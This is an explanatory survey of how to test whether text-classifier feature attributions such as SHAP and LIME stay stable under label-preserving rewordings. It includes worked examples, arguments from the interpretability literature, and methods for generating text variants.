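# Testing model explanations for stability under label-preserving changes to the input

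## Feature attributions and label-preserving changes

A text classifier assigns a piece of text one of a fixed set of labels, such as "positive" or "negative" for a film review. Most current classifiers are neural networks, and nobody can read the reason for a prediction directly from their parameters. Researchers therefore run a second procedure that scores each word by how much it contributed to the prediction. One way to check these scores is to reword the text in a way that should not change its label, then recompute the scores and see how much they change.

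Sinha, Chen and colleagues (2021), in *Perturbing Inputs for Fragile Interpretations in Deep Natural Language Processing*, tested word swaps in film reviews. Their model classified the phrase "a sometimes tedious film" as negative with a confidence of 0.98. Replacing "tedious" with "exasperating" left the prediction negative, at 0.97, but shifted the centre of the scores (the average position in the sentence, with each position weighted by its score) by 0.82 of a position in a four-word phrase. Two more swaps produced "a occasionally exasperating flick", which was still classified as negative, though only at 0.57, with a shift of 0.95. A person would read these versions as much the same complaint, yet the highlighting differs for each. Sinha and colleagues searched for the swaps that moved the scores most, so the example shows how far scores can move but is little evidence of how far they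 usually do.

### The basic terms

A *feature attribution* is a list of scores for how much each input feature, usually a word, contributed to one prediction. A positive score means that the word pushed the output towards the class in question, and a negative score means that it pushed the output away. The *explainer* is the procedure that produces the attribution. The attribution is an estimate of the *rationale*, the part of the input that the model relies on for its prediction. *ERASER* (DeYoung, Jain and colleagues, 2019), a benchmark of seven datasets, also uses "rationale" for a snippet that a human annotator has marked as supporting the label, which may have little to do with the evidence the model uses.

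*Faithfulness* is how closely an attribution matches what the model used, and *plausibility* is how convincing it looks to people. Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, argue that researchers often confuse the two and that this is dangerous. They imagine a judge who sees a model's prediction about whether a defendant will reoffend, along with an explanation that the judge takes to be the model's reasoning. A convincing but unfaithful explanation may be the worst outcome here, since the judge has no reason to distrust it.

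Faithful attributions can also look absurd. In *Why Should I Trust You?*, Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin (2016) trained a classifier to separate newsgroup posts about Christianity from posts about atheism. It reached 94% accuracy on held-out posts, and for one post their explainer gave high scores to "Posting", "Host" and "Re". The model probably did rely on these irrelevant words, since "Posting" appeared in 22% of the training examples and 99% of those were in the atheism class. A reader who rejected the attribution as absurd would have missed this serious fault in the data.

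A *variant* is a copy of a text that a tester has edited to compare with the original. The edit is *label-preserving* if a competent reader would judge that the correct label stays the same. It is *prediction-preserving* if the model predicts the same label for both texts, whether or not that label is correct.

An edit can preserve the correct label without preserving the model's prediction, or the reverse. Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues (2020), in *Beyond Accuracy*, tested commercial sentiment services in late 2019 with what they called label-preserving perturbations, and checked whether the predictions held. One perturbation swapped place names in tweets to airlines, such as "Cuba" for "Canada", which should not affect whether the writer sounds happy. Google's service failed 20.8% of these tests. Conversely, adding "but it wasn't" to "I thought the plane would be awful" changes the correct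 label from negative to positive or neutral, so a model that outputs "negative" both times has kept its prediction even though the label changed. Two of the three commercial services failed every test that ended in a negation like this one.

Stability tests generally look for variants that keep both the correct label and the model's prediction. For faithfulness, though, the prediction matters more than the correct label. Jacovi and Goldberg advise against using human-provided labels in faithfulness evaluations, because an explainer should account for a model's wrong predictions as well as its right ones. A tester can follow this advice and still ask people whether a rewording changed the correct label, even if the model got that label wrong on the original input.

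*Stability* is the degree to which an attribution stays the same between a text and its variants. How much it should stay the same depends partly on how close the model's outputs are. An unchanged predicted label is a weak requirement, since the film example meets it despite the fall from 0.98 to 0.57. *On the Sensitivity and Stability of Model Interpretations in NLP* (Yin, Shi and colleagues, 2021) uses a stricter one. Its variants replace at most a set number of words with synonyms, and may change the model's output score by no more than a set threshold. "A occasionally exasperating flick" would fail this requirement if the threshold were small.

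### How SHAP scores a word

*A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (Lundberg and Lee, 2017) introduced SHAP (SHapley Additive exPlanations), an explainer that applies the Shapley value, a rule from cooperative game theory for dividing a team's winnings among players who contributed unequally. SHAP treats the words in the input as the players and the model's output as the winnings.

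Let $N$ be the set of the $n$ words in a text. Write $v(S)$ for the model's output, say its probability of "positive", when only the words in the subset $S$ are present. The score of word $i$ is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|S|!\,(n-|S|-1)!}{n!}\,\bigl[v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]$$

The term in brackets is the change in output when we add word $i$ to the words already in $S$. This change depends on which words are in $S$. For example, "good" raises the probability of "positive" on its own but may lower it after "not". The formula therefore averages the change over every possible $S$, and the fraction is the weight of each one. If we add the words to an empty text in random order, the fraction is the probability that exactly the words in $S$ come before word $i$. A SHAP score is thus the average change in output when we add a word, taken over all possible orders.

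The difficult part is $v(S)$, because most classifiers have no way to represent a missing word. Lundberg and Lee define $v(S)$ as the output we would expect on average if we knew only the words in $S$. For text, a common shortcut is to replace each missing word with a mask, a neutral placeholder. Sakib, Wang and colleagues (2026) do this with sentiment classifiers in *Empirical Characterization of Rationale Stability Under Controlled Perturbations for Explainable Pattern Recognition*.

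These choices lead to different scores. Sarpong and Commey (2026) describe the main options in *Local Additive Feature Attribution*, a survey of the mathematics behind such methods. We can average over texts that contain the words in $S$, fill the gaps from a reference collection without regard to the words in $S$, or use one fixed filler every time, as a mask does. The two kinds of averaging agree only when the features are statistically independent, which the words of a sentence aren't. Two people can therefore run SHAP correctly on the same model and text and get different attributions. Sarpong and Commey conclude that every feature-attribution method makes assumptions, and that anyone who publishes an attribution should state the ones behind it.

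SHAP scores also add up. If $\phi_0 = v(\varnothing)$ is the output with every word missing, then the output on the full text is

$$f(x) = \phi_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{n} \phi_i$$

Lundberg and Lee call this property local accuracy. They prove that, for a given treatment of missing words, the Shapley formula is the only additive attribution that satisfies local accuracy and two further properties. First, a feature absent from the input scores zero. Second, if the model changes so that a word contributes at least as much as before in every context, the word's score does not go down. Additivity matters for stability because if a rewording changes the model's probability while $\phi_0$ stays the same, at least one score must change too.

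Computing the scores exactly is rarely feasible. Each word is either present or missing, so a text of $n$ words has $2^n$ subsets, and the formula requires the model's output on every one. Ten words take 1,024 model calls, and thirty take about a billion. Practical versions estimate the scores from a sample of subsets, which introduces some sampling error. Sakib and colleagues allow 100 evaluations per text.

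### Other explainers

LIME, introduced by Ribeiro, Singh and Guestrin, deletes random sets of words from a text, records the model's output on each reduced text, and fits a linear model to the results, giving more weight to reduced texts closer to the original. Each word's score is its coefficient in the linear model. Lundberg and Lee showed that one choice of weights makes these scores Shapley values.

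Occlusion, or leave-one-out, removes one word at a time and scores each word by the drop in the model's output. Li, Monroe and Jurafsky (2016) applied this method to sentiment models in *Understanding Neural Networks through Representation Erasure*. They found words with strongly negative scores, such as "bonehead" in "the smartest bonehead comedy of the summer", whose removal improved the model's prediction.

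Gradient methods give each word a single score based on how fast the output would change under a tiny change to the vector that represents the word. They fail where the output has levelled off. *Axiomatic Attribution for Deep Networks* (Sundararajan, Taly and Yan, 2017) gives a one-variable example in which increasing the input raises the output from 0 to 1, but the gradient at the final input is zero.

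Integrated gradients starts from a baseline input, such as a vector of zeros for every word. It averages the gradients along the straight line from the baseline to the real input, then multiplies the average by the difference between the two inputs. The scores add up to the difference between the model's outputs on the real input and the baseline, so they depend on the choice of baseline, much as SHAP scores depend on the choice of mask.

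### "Not good" and "not great"

A two-word text is short enough to compute SHAP values by hand. An invented classifier gives the following probabilities of "positive", with a mask replacing any missing word.

| Words present | Original: "not good" | Variant: "not great" |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| "not" alone | 0.4 | 0.4 |
| "good" or "great" alone | 0.9 | 0.95 |
| Both | 0.1 | 0.2 |

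Two words can arrive in two orders, each with weight ½. If "not" arrives first, it lowers the probability from 0.5 to 0.4, a change of −0.1. If it arrives after "good", it lowers the probability from 0.9 to 0.1, a change of −0.8. Its score is the average of these changes, −0.45. For "good", the changes are +0.4 when it arrives first and −0.3 when it arrives after "not", which average +0.05. The two scores sum to −0.40, the total change from 0.5 to 0.1.

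When "great" replaces "good", the changes for "not" are −0.1 and −0.75, so its score is −0.425. The changes for "great" are +0.45 and −0.2, so its score is +0.125. The scores sum to −0.30, the change from 0.5 to 0.2.

The predicted label is negative both times, and a competent reader would agree. "Not" has the larger score in both texts, and the signs match. But the score of the second word is two and a half times what it was, enough to show up in the highlighting. The scores add up to the classifier's output, so they have to reflect its slightly lower confidence for "not great" than for "not good". We used all four subsets, so there is no sampling error, and the explainer is not at fault. A test that required identical scores would reject an exactly correct SHAP calculation.

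On the same classifier, occlusion gives "good" a negative score, where SHAP gave it a small positive one. Removing "not" from "not good" raises the probability from 0.1 to 0.9, so "not" scores −0.8. Removing "good" raises it from 0.1 to 0.4, so "good" scores −0.3. Occlusion measures only the effect of "good" after "not", while SHAP averages that with the effect of "good" alone. A stability test can't show which explanation is better, because both explainers' scores keep their signs and ranking when "great" replaces "good" (occlusion then gives "not" −0.75 and "great" −0.2).

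### The steps of a stability test

Some testers apply random edits and report the average change in attribution. Others run a *worst-case search*, which looks for the permitted variant that changes the attribution most. In Sinha and colleagues' search, the program starts with the words that matter most to the prediction, tries up to 50 near-synonyms for each, discards candidates that change the predicted label, and keeps the one that changes the attribution scores most. With either approach, the tester also needs to measure the *repeat-run variation*, the difference between attributions when the same explainer runs again on the same unchanged text. Otherwise, the tester could mistake randomness in the explainer for an effect of the rewording.

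A full test runs as follows:

1. Fix the model, the explainer and its settings, including what stands in for a missing word.
2. Compute the attribution of each original text several times, and record the repeat-run variation.
3. Write variants that should keep the correct label, and have readers check that they do.
4. Run the model on the variants, and keep those with the same predicted label and, in a stricter test, nearly the same probability.
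5. Compute the attribution of each remaining variant with the same settings.
6. Match the words of each variant to those of the original, and measure how far the two attributions differ.
7. Compare that difference with the repeat-run variation, and where it is clearly larger, find out whether the model or the explainer caused it.

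## Why attributions should stay the same when the label does, and when they should not

A large change in an attribution is a reason for suspicion only if we had grounds to expect no change. Those grounds usually take the form of an argument with three premises:

1. *Same content*: the edit leaves alone everything in the text that bears on the correct label.
2. *Same treatment*: the model handles the original and the variant in the same way.
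3. *Faithful report*: each attribution matches what the model did with that text.

If all three hold, the two attributions should agree.

If the attributions differ, at least one premise is false, but the two lists of scores alone don't show which. When "exasperating" replaced "tedious" in the film review, the edit may have made the complaint harsher. The model may also have relied on "tedious" in one version and on "film" in the other, or the explainer may have scored one version incorrectly.

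If the model treats both texts alike and both attributions are accurate, the attributions will agree, whatever the edit did to the meaning. Keeping the content the same makes it reasonable to expect the same treatment, because a model that has learned the task well should not react to a change that is irrelevant to the task. If the attributions disagree, the model treated the texts differently, at least one attribution is inaccurate, or both. Anyone who uses stability to judge explainers therefore has to rule out a change in the model's treatment, or assume that there was none.

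### The case for expecting stability

*On the Robustness of Interpretability Methods* (Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola, 2018) gives two reasons why similar inputs should have similar explanations. First, an explanation that is valid around an input should stay roughly constant near that input. Second, if people want to use the explanation to predict the model's behaviour on nearby inputs, they can use it in place of the model only where the explanation changes little.

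Both reasons concern explanations that are meant to cover a region. They don't apply to an explanation that makes a claim about only one prediction, but people seldom want only that. Zhou, Ribeiro and Shah (2022), in *EXSUM*, argue that people look at attributions of single texts to learn how the model behaves in general, and that they do this carelessly. In one review, SHAP gave the word "memorable" a score of 0.48 on a scale from −1 to 1. A reader might conclude that words even more positive than "memorable" score at least 0.48, but only 3.1% of such words in the test data did. To get a rule that was right 90% of the time, Zhou and colleagues had to widen the range to between −0.01 and 1, which means little more than that positive words rarely have negative scores. The example shows how much people lose when an attribution fails to carry over from one text to the next, although it was not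 a stability test, since the words appeared in unrelated sentences.

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola turn their requirement into a measurement. If $e(x)$ is the attribution of input $x$, they look for the nearby input $x'$ that gives the largest value of

$$\hat{L}(x) = \max_{x' \text{ near } x} \frac{\lVert e(x) - e(x') \rVert}{\lVert x - x' \rVert}$$

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola measure stability as the change in the attribution divided by the change in the input. They consider only nearby inputs, because distant inputs need not share an explanation. They don't set a generally acceptable value, since that depends on the purpose of the explanation. Instead, they use the ratio to compare explainers, and LIME and SHAP do poorly.

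The ratio suits images and tables of numbers because we can change them by tiny amounts. Jacovi and Goldberg note that such measures are hard to apply to language because we can't change words this way. A stability test on text relies on a reader's judgement that the label stays the same, rather than on a small distance between inputs. This weakens the argument somewhat, because the model may use very different vectors for two texts that a reader finds close in meaning.

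Under what Jacovi and Goldberg call the prediction assumption, a model makes similar decisions on similar inputs if and only if its reasoning is similar. It follows that an explainer is unfaithful if it gives different explanations for similar inputs with similar outputs. The stability test relies on only half of the assumption, the step from similar decisions to similar reasoning. Jacovi and Goldberg identify the assumption as one that other researchers' tests depend on, but they leave the debate over its merits to later work, so it would be a mistake to cite them as having established it.

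Jacovi and Goldberg also point out that one clear counterexample is enough to show that an explainer is unfaithful under the assumption, while proving it faithful would require a very large number of cases, perhaps every possible input. Researchers have therefore produced many counterexamples, which Jacovi and Goldberg think is unproductive. An explanation simplifies the model, so it will always be wrong for some inputs. They would rather know how faithful an explainer is for a particular model and task, or for a particular region of inputs. On that view, a tester should report how often attributions change for a given kind of text, and should not reject an explainer over one bad example.

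Hancox-Li (2020), in *Robustness in Machine Learning Explanations*, offers a philosophical defence. Scientists have long had more confidence in a result that survives changes to the assumptions, the data and the method, because an accident in any one of these would probably not survive. Hancox-Li applies the same idea to explanations, and finds it troubling for three reasons that LIME and SHAP scores can jump when the input barely moves:

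- Measurements have limited precision, so an explanation that depends on tiny differences may depend on measurement error.
- We normally expect a model to process neighbouring inputs in similar ways, especially if they lead to the same output, so the jump raises doubts about whether the scores describe the model.
- Similar events in the world usually have similar explanations, apart from a few chaotic systems, so the jump also raises doubts about whether the scores reflect any real pattern.

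The worry about precision applies quite well to text. A reviewer's choice between "film" and "flick" is nearly accidental, so the explanation of a prediction should not depend on it. The worry about the model restates the same-treatment premise as something we would normally expect. The worry about real patterns is different in kind, because it remains even if the scores perfectly describe an erratic model.

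### When the model's reasons change

Ju, Zhang and colleagues (2021), in *Logic Traps in Evaluating Attribution Scores*, dispute the premise that a model treats two texts the same way when it gives them the same label. Their third "logic trap" is blaming the attribution method for a change in the model's reasoning. A predicted label is one of a few possible outcomes of a long calculation, so it reveals very little about that calculation. In a task with two labels, a model that guessed at random would give both texts the same label half the time.

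They criticize Sinha and colleagues, among others, for taking the results of word swaps as evidence that integrated gradients and LIME are fragile. In the film review, the model's confidence had fallen so far by the last variant that a faithful attribution might have had to change too.

Ju and colleagues wanted to show directly that a model can make the same prediction for different reasons. They couldn't use an explainer for this, because the reliability of explainers was in dispute, so they built a model in two parts. An extractor reads the whole text and selects some of the words, and a classifier predicts the label from those words alone. If the selection changes, the classifier has based its prediction on different evidence.

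Ju and colleagues trained one such model on SST-2, a collection of sentences from film reviews labeled positive or negative. The extractor kept about 20% of the words, and the model reached 85.6% accuracy. They then used TextFooler, a program that swaps words for near-synonyms, to generate variants of each sentence. Among the variants that kept the predicted label, they looked for the one whose selected words overlapped least with the original selection. They counted a synonym as the same word, so replacing "tedious" with "exasperating" in the selection would not have counted as a change.

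The F1 score measures the overlap between two selections of words. It is 1 when they are identical and 0 when they have no word in common. For selections of equal size, it is the share of words they have in common. Average F1 on SST-2 was 0.32 with 10% of the words edited and 0.18 with 20% edited. The search found a variant whose selection had no overlap with the original selection for 31.8% of the sentences at 10% and 50.5% at 20%.

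The effect was smaller on MNLI, where the model decides whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it, or does neither. The extractor kept 40% of the words. On the two parts of the test data, F1 was 0.43 and 0.52 with 10% of the words edited, and 0.37 and 0.43 with 20% edited. But the model's accuracy was only about 66%, so the basis for its predictions may have been unstable even before the edits.

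These results refute the idea that an unchanged prediction guarantees unchanged reasons. They are much weaker evidence about how often reasons change under ordinary rewording, since the search picked the worst variant it could find for each text. The model's design probably also made the change look bigger, because the extractor keeps only about four words of a twenty-word sentence, and a small change in how it ranks words can drop one from the selection. If a review calls a film both "charming" and "delightful", switching from one word to the other changes the evidence but not so much the kind of reason. However, Ju and colleagues treat similar selections as necessary but not sufficient for similar reasoning, so the classifier may have reasoned differently even where the selections matched.

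Zhou and colleagues give a simpler counterexample that involves no search. A decision tree reaches its prediction through a series of yes-or-no questions. Suppose the first question is whether a certain feature is above 3, and two inputs are identical except that this feature is 2.99 in one and 3.01 in the other. The inputs go down different branches, where the tree may use completely different features, so Zhou and colleagues conclude that correct explanations of the two predictions should be different.

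If both branches end in the same label, the two inputs would pass the usual checks of a stability test. But even a perfectly accurate explainer would score very badly on Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's ratio, which divides the difference between the attributions by the distance between the inputs. Suppose the correct attributions differ by 1. The inputs are 0.02 apart, so the ratio is 50. For 2.999 and 3.001 it is 500, and it grows without limit as the inputs approach the threshold from either side.

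For SHAP, we can work out how much sameness in the model would be enough. Match each word of the variant to one word of the original, and write $v'(S)$ for the variant's version of the output $v(S)$. Suppose the two differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every subset $S$. Each difference $v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$ in the SHAP formula can then change by at most $2\varepsilon$, and so can their weighted average, the score itself:

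$$|\phi_i - \phi'_i| \le 2\varepsilon$$

for every word $i$. It follows that if an exact SHAP score changes by 0.3, the model's outputs must differ by at least 0.15 on some partly masked version of the two texts. The usual check compares the outputs on the full texts, which is only one of the subsets. The full texts could have exactly the same probability while the outputs differ widely on many of the others. In that case the change in the SHAP scores would be a correct result about the model, though one can still dispute whether outputs on masked texts reveal what the model relied on in the full text.

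To make it more credible that a model treats the original and changed inputs the same way, Ju and colleagues suggest testing explainers on models trained to resist adversarial attacks and excluding low-confidence predictions. Both restrictions limit how widely the results apply. An explainer that is stable on a model trained this way may still be unstable on the model in use.

The philosophers Schuster and Boge (2025), in *How can we trust opaque systems?*, still require every explanation method to give similar explanations for similar input-output pairs and distinct explanations for distinct pairs. They hold that explanations that fail this requirement cannot count as reliable. This is too strong as a claim about accuracy, because the requirement ignores how the model gets from input to output. An accurate explainer of the model that Ju and colleagues built would therefore fail it.

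It is more convincing as a claim about what a user can know. Schuster and Boge stress that we usually have no correct explanation to compare an attribution with. A user who sees the scores jump, and has no other access to the model, can't tell whether the explainer is faulty or is accurately describing an erratic model. That user would be right to withhold trust until there is more evidence, even if the attribution later turns out to be accurate.

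Their demand for distinct explanations also keeps an explainer from passing a stability test too easily. An explainer that gives every word in every text a score of zero is perfectly stable but useless. A less extreme explainer could give nearly the same scores to two similar texts even though the model labels one positive and the other negative. Schuster and Boge point out that this would conceal a weakness in the model. Attributions should usually change when the prediction does, even if the edit is small.

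### What the explanation is for

Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola anticipated the objection that we can't expect an explanation to be more stable than the model. They imagine an image classifier that relies on the object in the picture and, for some pictures, on background noise too. For debugging, where the aim is to trace an output back to its inputs, they think an explanation should probably include the noise. If the aim is to understand both the model and the thing it models, they think the explanation should focus on features that the model uses consistently across similar inputs. The explanation may then need to be more stable than the model.

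If this reply is right, an accurate report can be unstable, so part of the original argument no longer holds. An explanation that is more stable than the model also has to leave out some of what the model did. Suppose "tedious", or the synonym that replaces it, scores −0.6 in half the variants of a review and 0 in the other half. The average is −0.3, which is stable but describes none of the individual predictions. It may be a fair summary of how the model handles this group of texts, but it is wrong as an account of why the model called this particular review negative.

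In *Evaluating the Robustness of Interpretability Methods through Explanation Invariance and Equivariance*, Crabbé and van der Schaar (2023) propose this kind of averaging to make explanations steadier, but say it makes sense only if the model's output stays the same under the edits. Their advice is therefore more cautious than Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola's on the open question of whether to smooth over a model's erratic behaviour.

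A developer can avoid the conflict by making the model itself steadier. In a second paper from the same year, *Towards Robust Interpretability with Self-Explaining Neural Networks*, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola build a network whose explanation is part of its calculation. In the simplest version, the output is

$$f(x) = \sum_i \theta_i(x)\, x_i$$

This looks like a linear model, except that the coefficients $\theta_i$ depend on the input. By the product rule, the rate at which the output changes with feature $j$ is

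$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial x_j} = \theta_j(x) + \sum_i x_i \frac{\partial \theta_i}{\partial x_j}$$

If the coefficients are constant around an input, the sum on the right is zero, and $\theta_j(x)$ is exactly the effect of a small change in feature $j$. During training, Alvarez-Melis and Jaakkola penalise the network for the gap between its coefficients and its true rates of change, which pushes the coefficients to vary slowly. A heavier penalty favours stability over predictive performance, so it may reduce accuracy. Because the training makes the model itself more stable, its explanations can be stable without smoothing over what the model did.

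Hancox-Li doubts that even debugging can do without stable explanations, and the disagreement is over what debugging includes. An accurate description of a model's mathematics is enough to check that its outputs follow from that mathematics. But developers usually also want to improve the model, so they must decide which features to change and what data to collect. Hancox-Li thinks these decisions require explanations that reflect patterns in the world.

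Finding a fault and repairing it seem to require different information. With the newsgroup classifier that relied on "Posting", an accurate attribution for a single post was enough to show that something was wrong. If a rewording had made the model switch from "Posting" to "Host", an explanation that stayed the same would have hidden part of the fault. But to decide how to repair the training data, the developers would want to know which words the model relies on across many posts.

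### What "unchanged" can mean

Reading "unchanged" to mean that every score must be equal is too strict, as the example of "not good" and "not great" showed.

A weaker reading is that the words must keep their ranking, which allows the scores to grow or shrink with the model's confidence. This works well for words with large scores but badly for those with scores near zero. If "the" scores 0.02 and "of" scores 0.01, a trivial change can reverse their order, and a long text may contain dozens of such pairs.

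Neither reading specifies which scores to compare. Crabbé and van der Schaar answer this for edits that rearrange an input. Let $g$ be a rearrangement, $gx$ the rearranged input, and $e(x)$ the attribution. The attribution is *invariant* if $e(gx) = e(x)$, so that the list of scores stays the same. It is *equivariant* if $e(gx) = g\,e(x)$, so that each score moves with its feature.

Feature attributions should be equivariant, so that when the words of an input are reordered, each score moves with its word. Suppose the scores for "tedious film" are −0.6 for "tedious" and 0.1 for "film", and we reverse the words. An invariant attribution would keep −0.6 in first place and so assign it to "film". An equivariant one would give 0.1 and then −0.6, which keeps −0.6 on "tedious". Crabbé and van der Schaar measure agreement with cosine similarity, which is 1 when one list of scores is a positive multiple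 of the other. If we compare the equivariant scores from before and after the reversal position by position, the similarity is about −0.32. If we first match the scores by word, it is 1. A tester who skipped this step would mistake a perfectly stable attribution for a very unstable one.

Crabbé and van der Schaar's text experiment used film reviews and a bag-of-words model. Shuffling a review's words may destroy its meaning for a human reader, but the model ignores word order, so its output is guaranteed to stay the same. Any failure of equivariance therefore counts against the explainer.

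Some explainers fail tests of this kind. Crabbé and van der Schaar found, across several kinds of data, that explainers with a random baseline, such as the SHAP variant Gradient Shap, had no guarantee of equivariance. They prove that explainers that use gradients or replace features are equivariant if the baseline stays the same under the rearrangement. A baseline with the same filler in every position meets this condition.

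Synonym swaps don't offer the same certainty, because a real model's output nearly always changes a little. Crabbé and van der Schaar warn that a small change in the output doesn't guarantee a small change in the attribution. They trained image classifiers whose predictions stayed almost the same when a picture was rotated or reflected, and found that the gradients no longer rotated or reflected with it. This can happen because a function can have a steep slope even when its value barely changes. If an output ripples up and down by only 0.001 but the ripple repeats every 0.0001 units, its slope reaches more than 60, so an attribution based on gradients can change a lot.

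After a synonym swap, attributions can reasonably count as unchanged if each score stays with its word or passes to the word that replaced it, as from "tedious" to "exasperating", and if the words with the largest scores keep their signs and roughly their order. The sizes of the scores may change, and a tester should allow larger changes where the model's output has changed more.

### Which kinds of trust need stability

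An attribution does not need to be stable if we only want to know what the model relied on in one text. The model may have relied on something else in the variant, and an attribution that stayed the same would then be wrong about one of the two texts. This applies to a developer tracing a single error or an investigator reconstructing a single decision. For them, an accurate attribution that changes sharply under a harmless rewording may be the most useful thing they find, because it exposes a fault in the model that they could not see from the predicted label.

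Attributions need to be stable when people use them to predict what the model will do with other texts. If a company claims that its classifier marks certain reviews as negative because of words like "tedious", a variant of one of those reviews in which "exasperating" scores zero counts against the claim. This is true whether the model relied on different words or the explainer made a mistake. The attribution only has to be stable across the texts the claim covers, so an explanation that is stable for short film reviews may be enough for someone who works only with those.

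Stability is also necessary when people want to learn about the world from the model, as when doctors use attributions to suggest causes of a disease. But stability across rewordings is not enough for this purpose. Hancox-Li points out that many equally accurate models can fit the same data and give different explanations. Dong and Rudin found this with data on reoffending: among models of nearly equal accuracy, those that gave more importance to race gave less to criminal history. An attribution could be perfectly stable for one of these models and still be a poor guide to why people reoffend.

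People affected by a decision are a harder case. Hancox-Li observes that they tend to take an explanation as a justification, particularly when the decision goes against them. Suppose a bank's model rejects a loan application and the attribution gives one sentence of the applicant's letter as the main reason, but a harmless rewording makes it give another. The explanation might be accurate and still be a poor justification, since the stated reason depends on incidental phrasing. Hancox-Li also worries that organisations could choose, from many equally good models, the one whose explanations look most acceptable. If harmless rewording also changes the explanation, it would give them another way to choose an acceptable one.

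Most stability tests aim to assess whether the explainer can be trusted. When the model treats the original and edited texts alike, as the bag-of-words model treats every ordering of a review, the explainer's attributions must be stable. If it is unclear whether the model treated the texts alike, an unstable attribution means that something is wrong with the model, the explainer or the edit, and the tester needs more evidence before blaming the explainer.

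## Writing variants of a text and checking that they keep the label

If an edit changes the correct label, an accurate attribution should usually change too, and a tester who misses the label change will mistake the correct change in attribution for instability. This can easily happen, because researchers wrote many rewording programs for *adversarial attacks*, in which the program edits a text until the model's prediction changes. A stability test needs variants on which the prediction stays the same, but a tester who reuses an attack program still relies on its criteria for preserving meaning, which are often loose.

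The table shows how the main methods might change an invented sentence, "Anna Berg is wasted in this tedious film."

| Method | Possible variant |
|---|---|
| Typing error | Anna Berg is wasted in this tediuos film. |
| WordNet synonym | Anna Berg is wasted in this tedious movie. |
| Neighbour in embedding space | Anna Berg is wasted in this tiresome film. |
| Masked language model | Anna Berg is wasted in this tedious sequel. |
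| Back-translation | Anna Berg's talent is wasted in this boring film. |
| Paraphrase by a large language model | This dreary picture squanders Anna Berg. |
| Name swap | Laura Stone is wasted in this tedious film. |
| Irrelevant text | Anna Berg is wasted in this tedious film. I saw it on a Tuesday. |

### Changing single words

A program can produce typing errors by swapping two neighbouring letters or leaving one out at random positions in a text. Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Robust Explanations for User Trust in Enterprise NLP Systems*, altered 5%, 10% or 20% of the characters in this way to imitate text from real users. Readers can easily correct a few errors, so the meaning usually survives, and every word keeps its place in the sentence. But an error can produce a different word, as when "I was scared throughout" becomes "I was sacred throughout". *From Untestable to Testable*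 (2026) lists such changes of meaning among the causes of false alarms in automatic tests. The model may also process an error very differently from a person, because many classifiers break an unfamiliar word into fragments, and the fragments of "tediuos" may have little in common with "tedious". At the 20% setting, a 100-character review has 20 altered positions, and even people may struggle to read it.

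WordNet is an electronic dictionary that groups words by sense. A program can replace a word with another from one of its groups. Zhang and colleagues leave out very common words such as "the", and pick a different word if WordNet has no synonym. Each candidate is a synonym in at least one sense, but the program may pick the wrong sense. "Wasted" can mean squandered, drunk or very thin, so a program might replace it with "emaciated" in "Anna Berg is wasted in this tedious film."

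A *word embedding* represents each word as a vector, and words that appear in similar contexts have similar vectors. Similar vectors are poor evidence that two words are synonyms, since "good" and "bad" appear in much the same contexts. Researchers therefore use *counter-fitted* embeddings, adjusted to pull synonyms together and push antonyms apart. TextFooler, which Ju and colleagues used, considers the 50 nearest neighbours of a word and requires each to have a cosine similarity of at least 0.5 with it. Sinha and colleagues also require the replacement to be the same part of speech as the original word. This method finds candidates for most words, and a tester can raise the similarity threshold to get closer synonyms.

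At the usual thresholds, many neighbours are related words with different meanings. *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language* (Morris, Lifland et al., 2020) shows that TextFooler changed "a riveting and surprisingly romantic ride" to "a baffling and surprisingly sappy motorbike", and "hardly memorable" to "just memorable". The second change removes the negation.

Burger, Chen and Le (2023), in *Are Your Explanations Reliable?*, replace words with their embedding neighbours but leave alone the words that scored highest in the original attribution, because replacing those would naturally change the attribution. In a patient's account of a skin rash, their program replaced "gets" with "becomes" and "regularly" with "consistently", which barely change the meaning. The restriction makes it harder to excuse a large change in the attribution as the result of replacing important words.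 However, it rules out swaps like "exasperating" for "tedious", so the test can't show whether an important word's score carries over to its synonym. Burger and colleagues acknowledge that their checks on single words may let through edits that damage the text as a whole.

A *masked language model* predicts a hidden word from the words around it. A program can hide one word of the text and take the model's best guesses as substitutes. BERT-Attack and BAE, two attack programs built on this idea, consider 48 and 50 guesses respectively. The result usually reads well because the model takes the context into account. But *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification* (Hauser, Meng and colleagues, 2021) points out that a word can fit the context without preserving the meaning. For example, "terrible" fits "the acting was ___" as well as "superb" does.

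### Rewriting or extending a text

Back-translation runs the text through a translation program into another language and back. Zhang and colleagues use German. The method changes wording and word order together and usually gives fluent sentences, but the tester can't control how much changes, and a short sentence may come back unchanged. Translation can also remove irony. "Just what the world needed, another sequel" could come back as "The world needed another sequel", which turns a complaint into praise.

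Researchers can have a large language model paraphrase a text, and they try to preserve the meaning through the wording of the prompt. *Class-Structure Preservation Beats Diversity* (2026) instructs the model to keep the original meaning and emotional tone exactly. *Same Question, Different Answers* (2026) uses one prompt to request a paraphrase that keeps meaning, intent and sentiment, and another to have a model judge whether people could use the two versions interchangeably. *On Robustness and Reliability of Benchmark-Based Evaluation of LLMs* (2025) requests five paraphrases at once and instructs the model to avoid negations. That is a sensible precaution for exam questions, but in a review, "hardly a dull moment" would have to become something like "lively throughout", which changes the text more than it seems to.

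Paraphrases come closest to how another person might have written the same review, but they may strengthen or weaken an opinion, or leave part of it out. They also make it harder to match words between the original and the paraphrase.

A template is a sentence with gaps, such as "[name] is wasted in this [negative adjective] film", which the tester fills from lists. The tester knows the correct label in advance and can produce thousands of variants whose words line up exactly. Template sentences are simpler than real reviews, so Ribeiro, Wu and colleagues also swapped names in existing texts, as with "Cuba" and "Canada" in the airline tweets. A swap can change the label if the name carries an opinion. "He is as funny as Charlie Chaplin" is praise, but it wouldn't be with most other names. Numbers need the same care, because changing "two stars" to "five stars" reverses a review.

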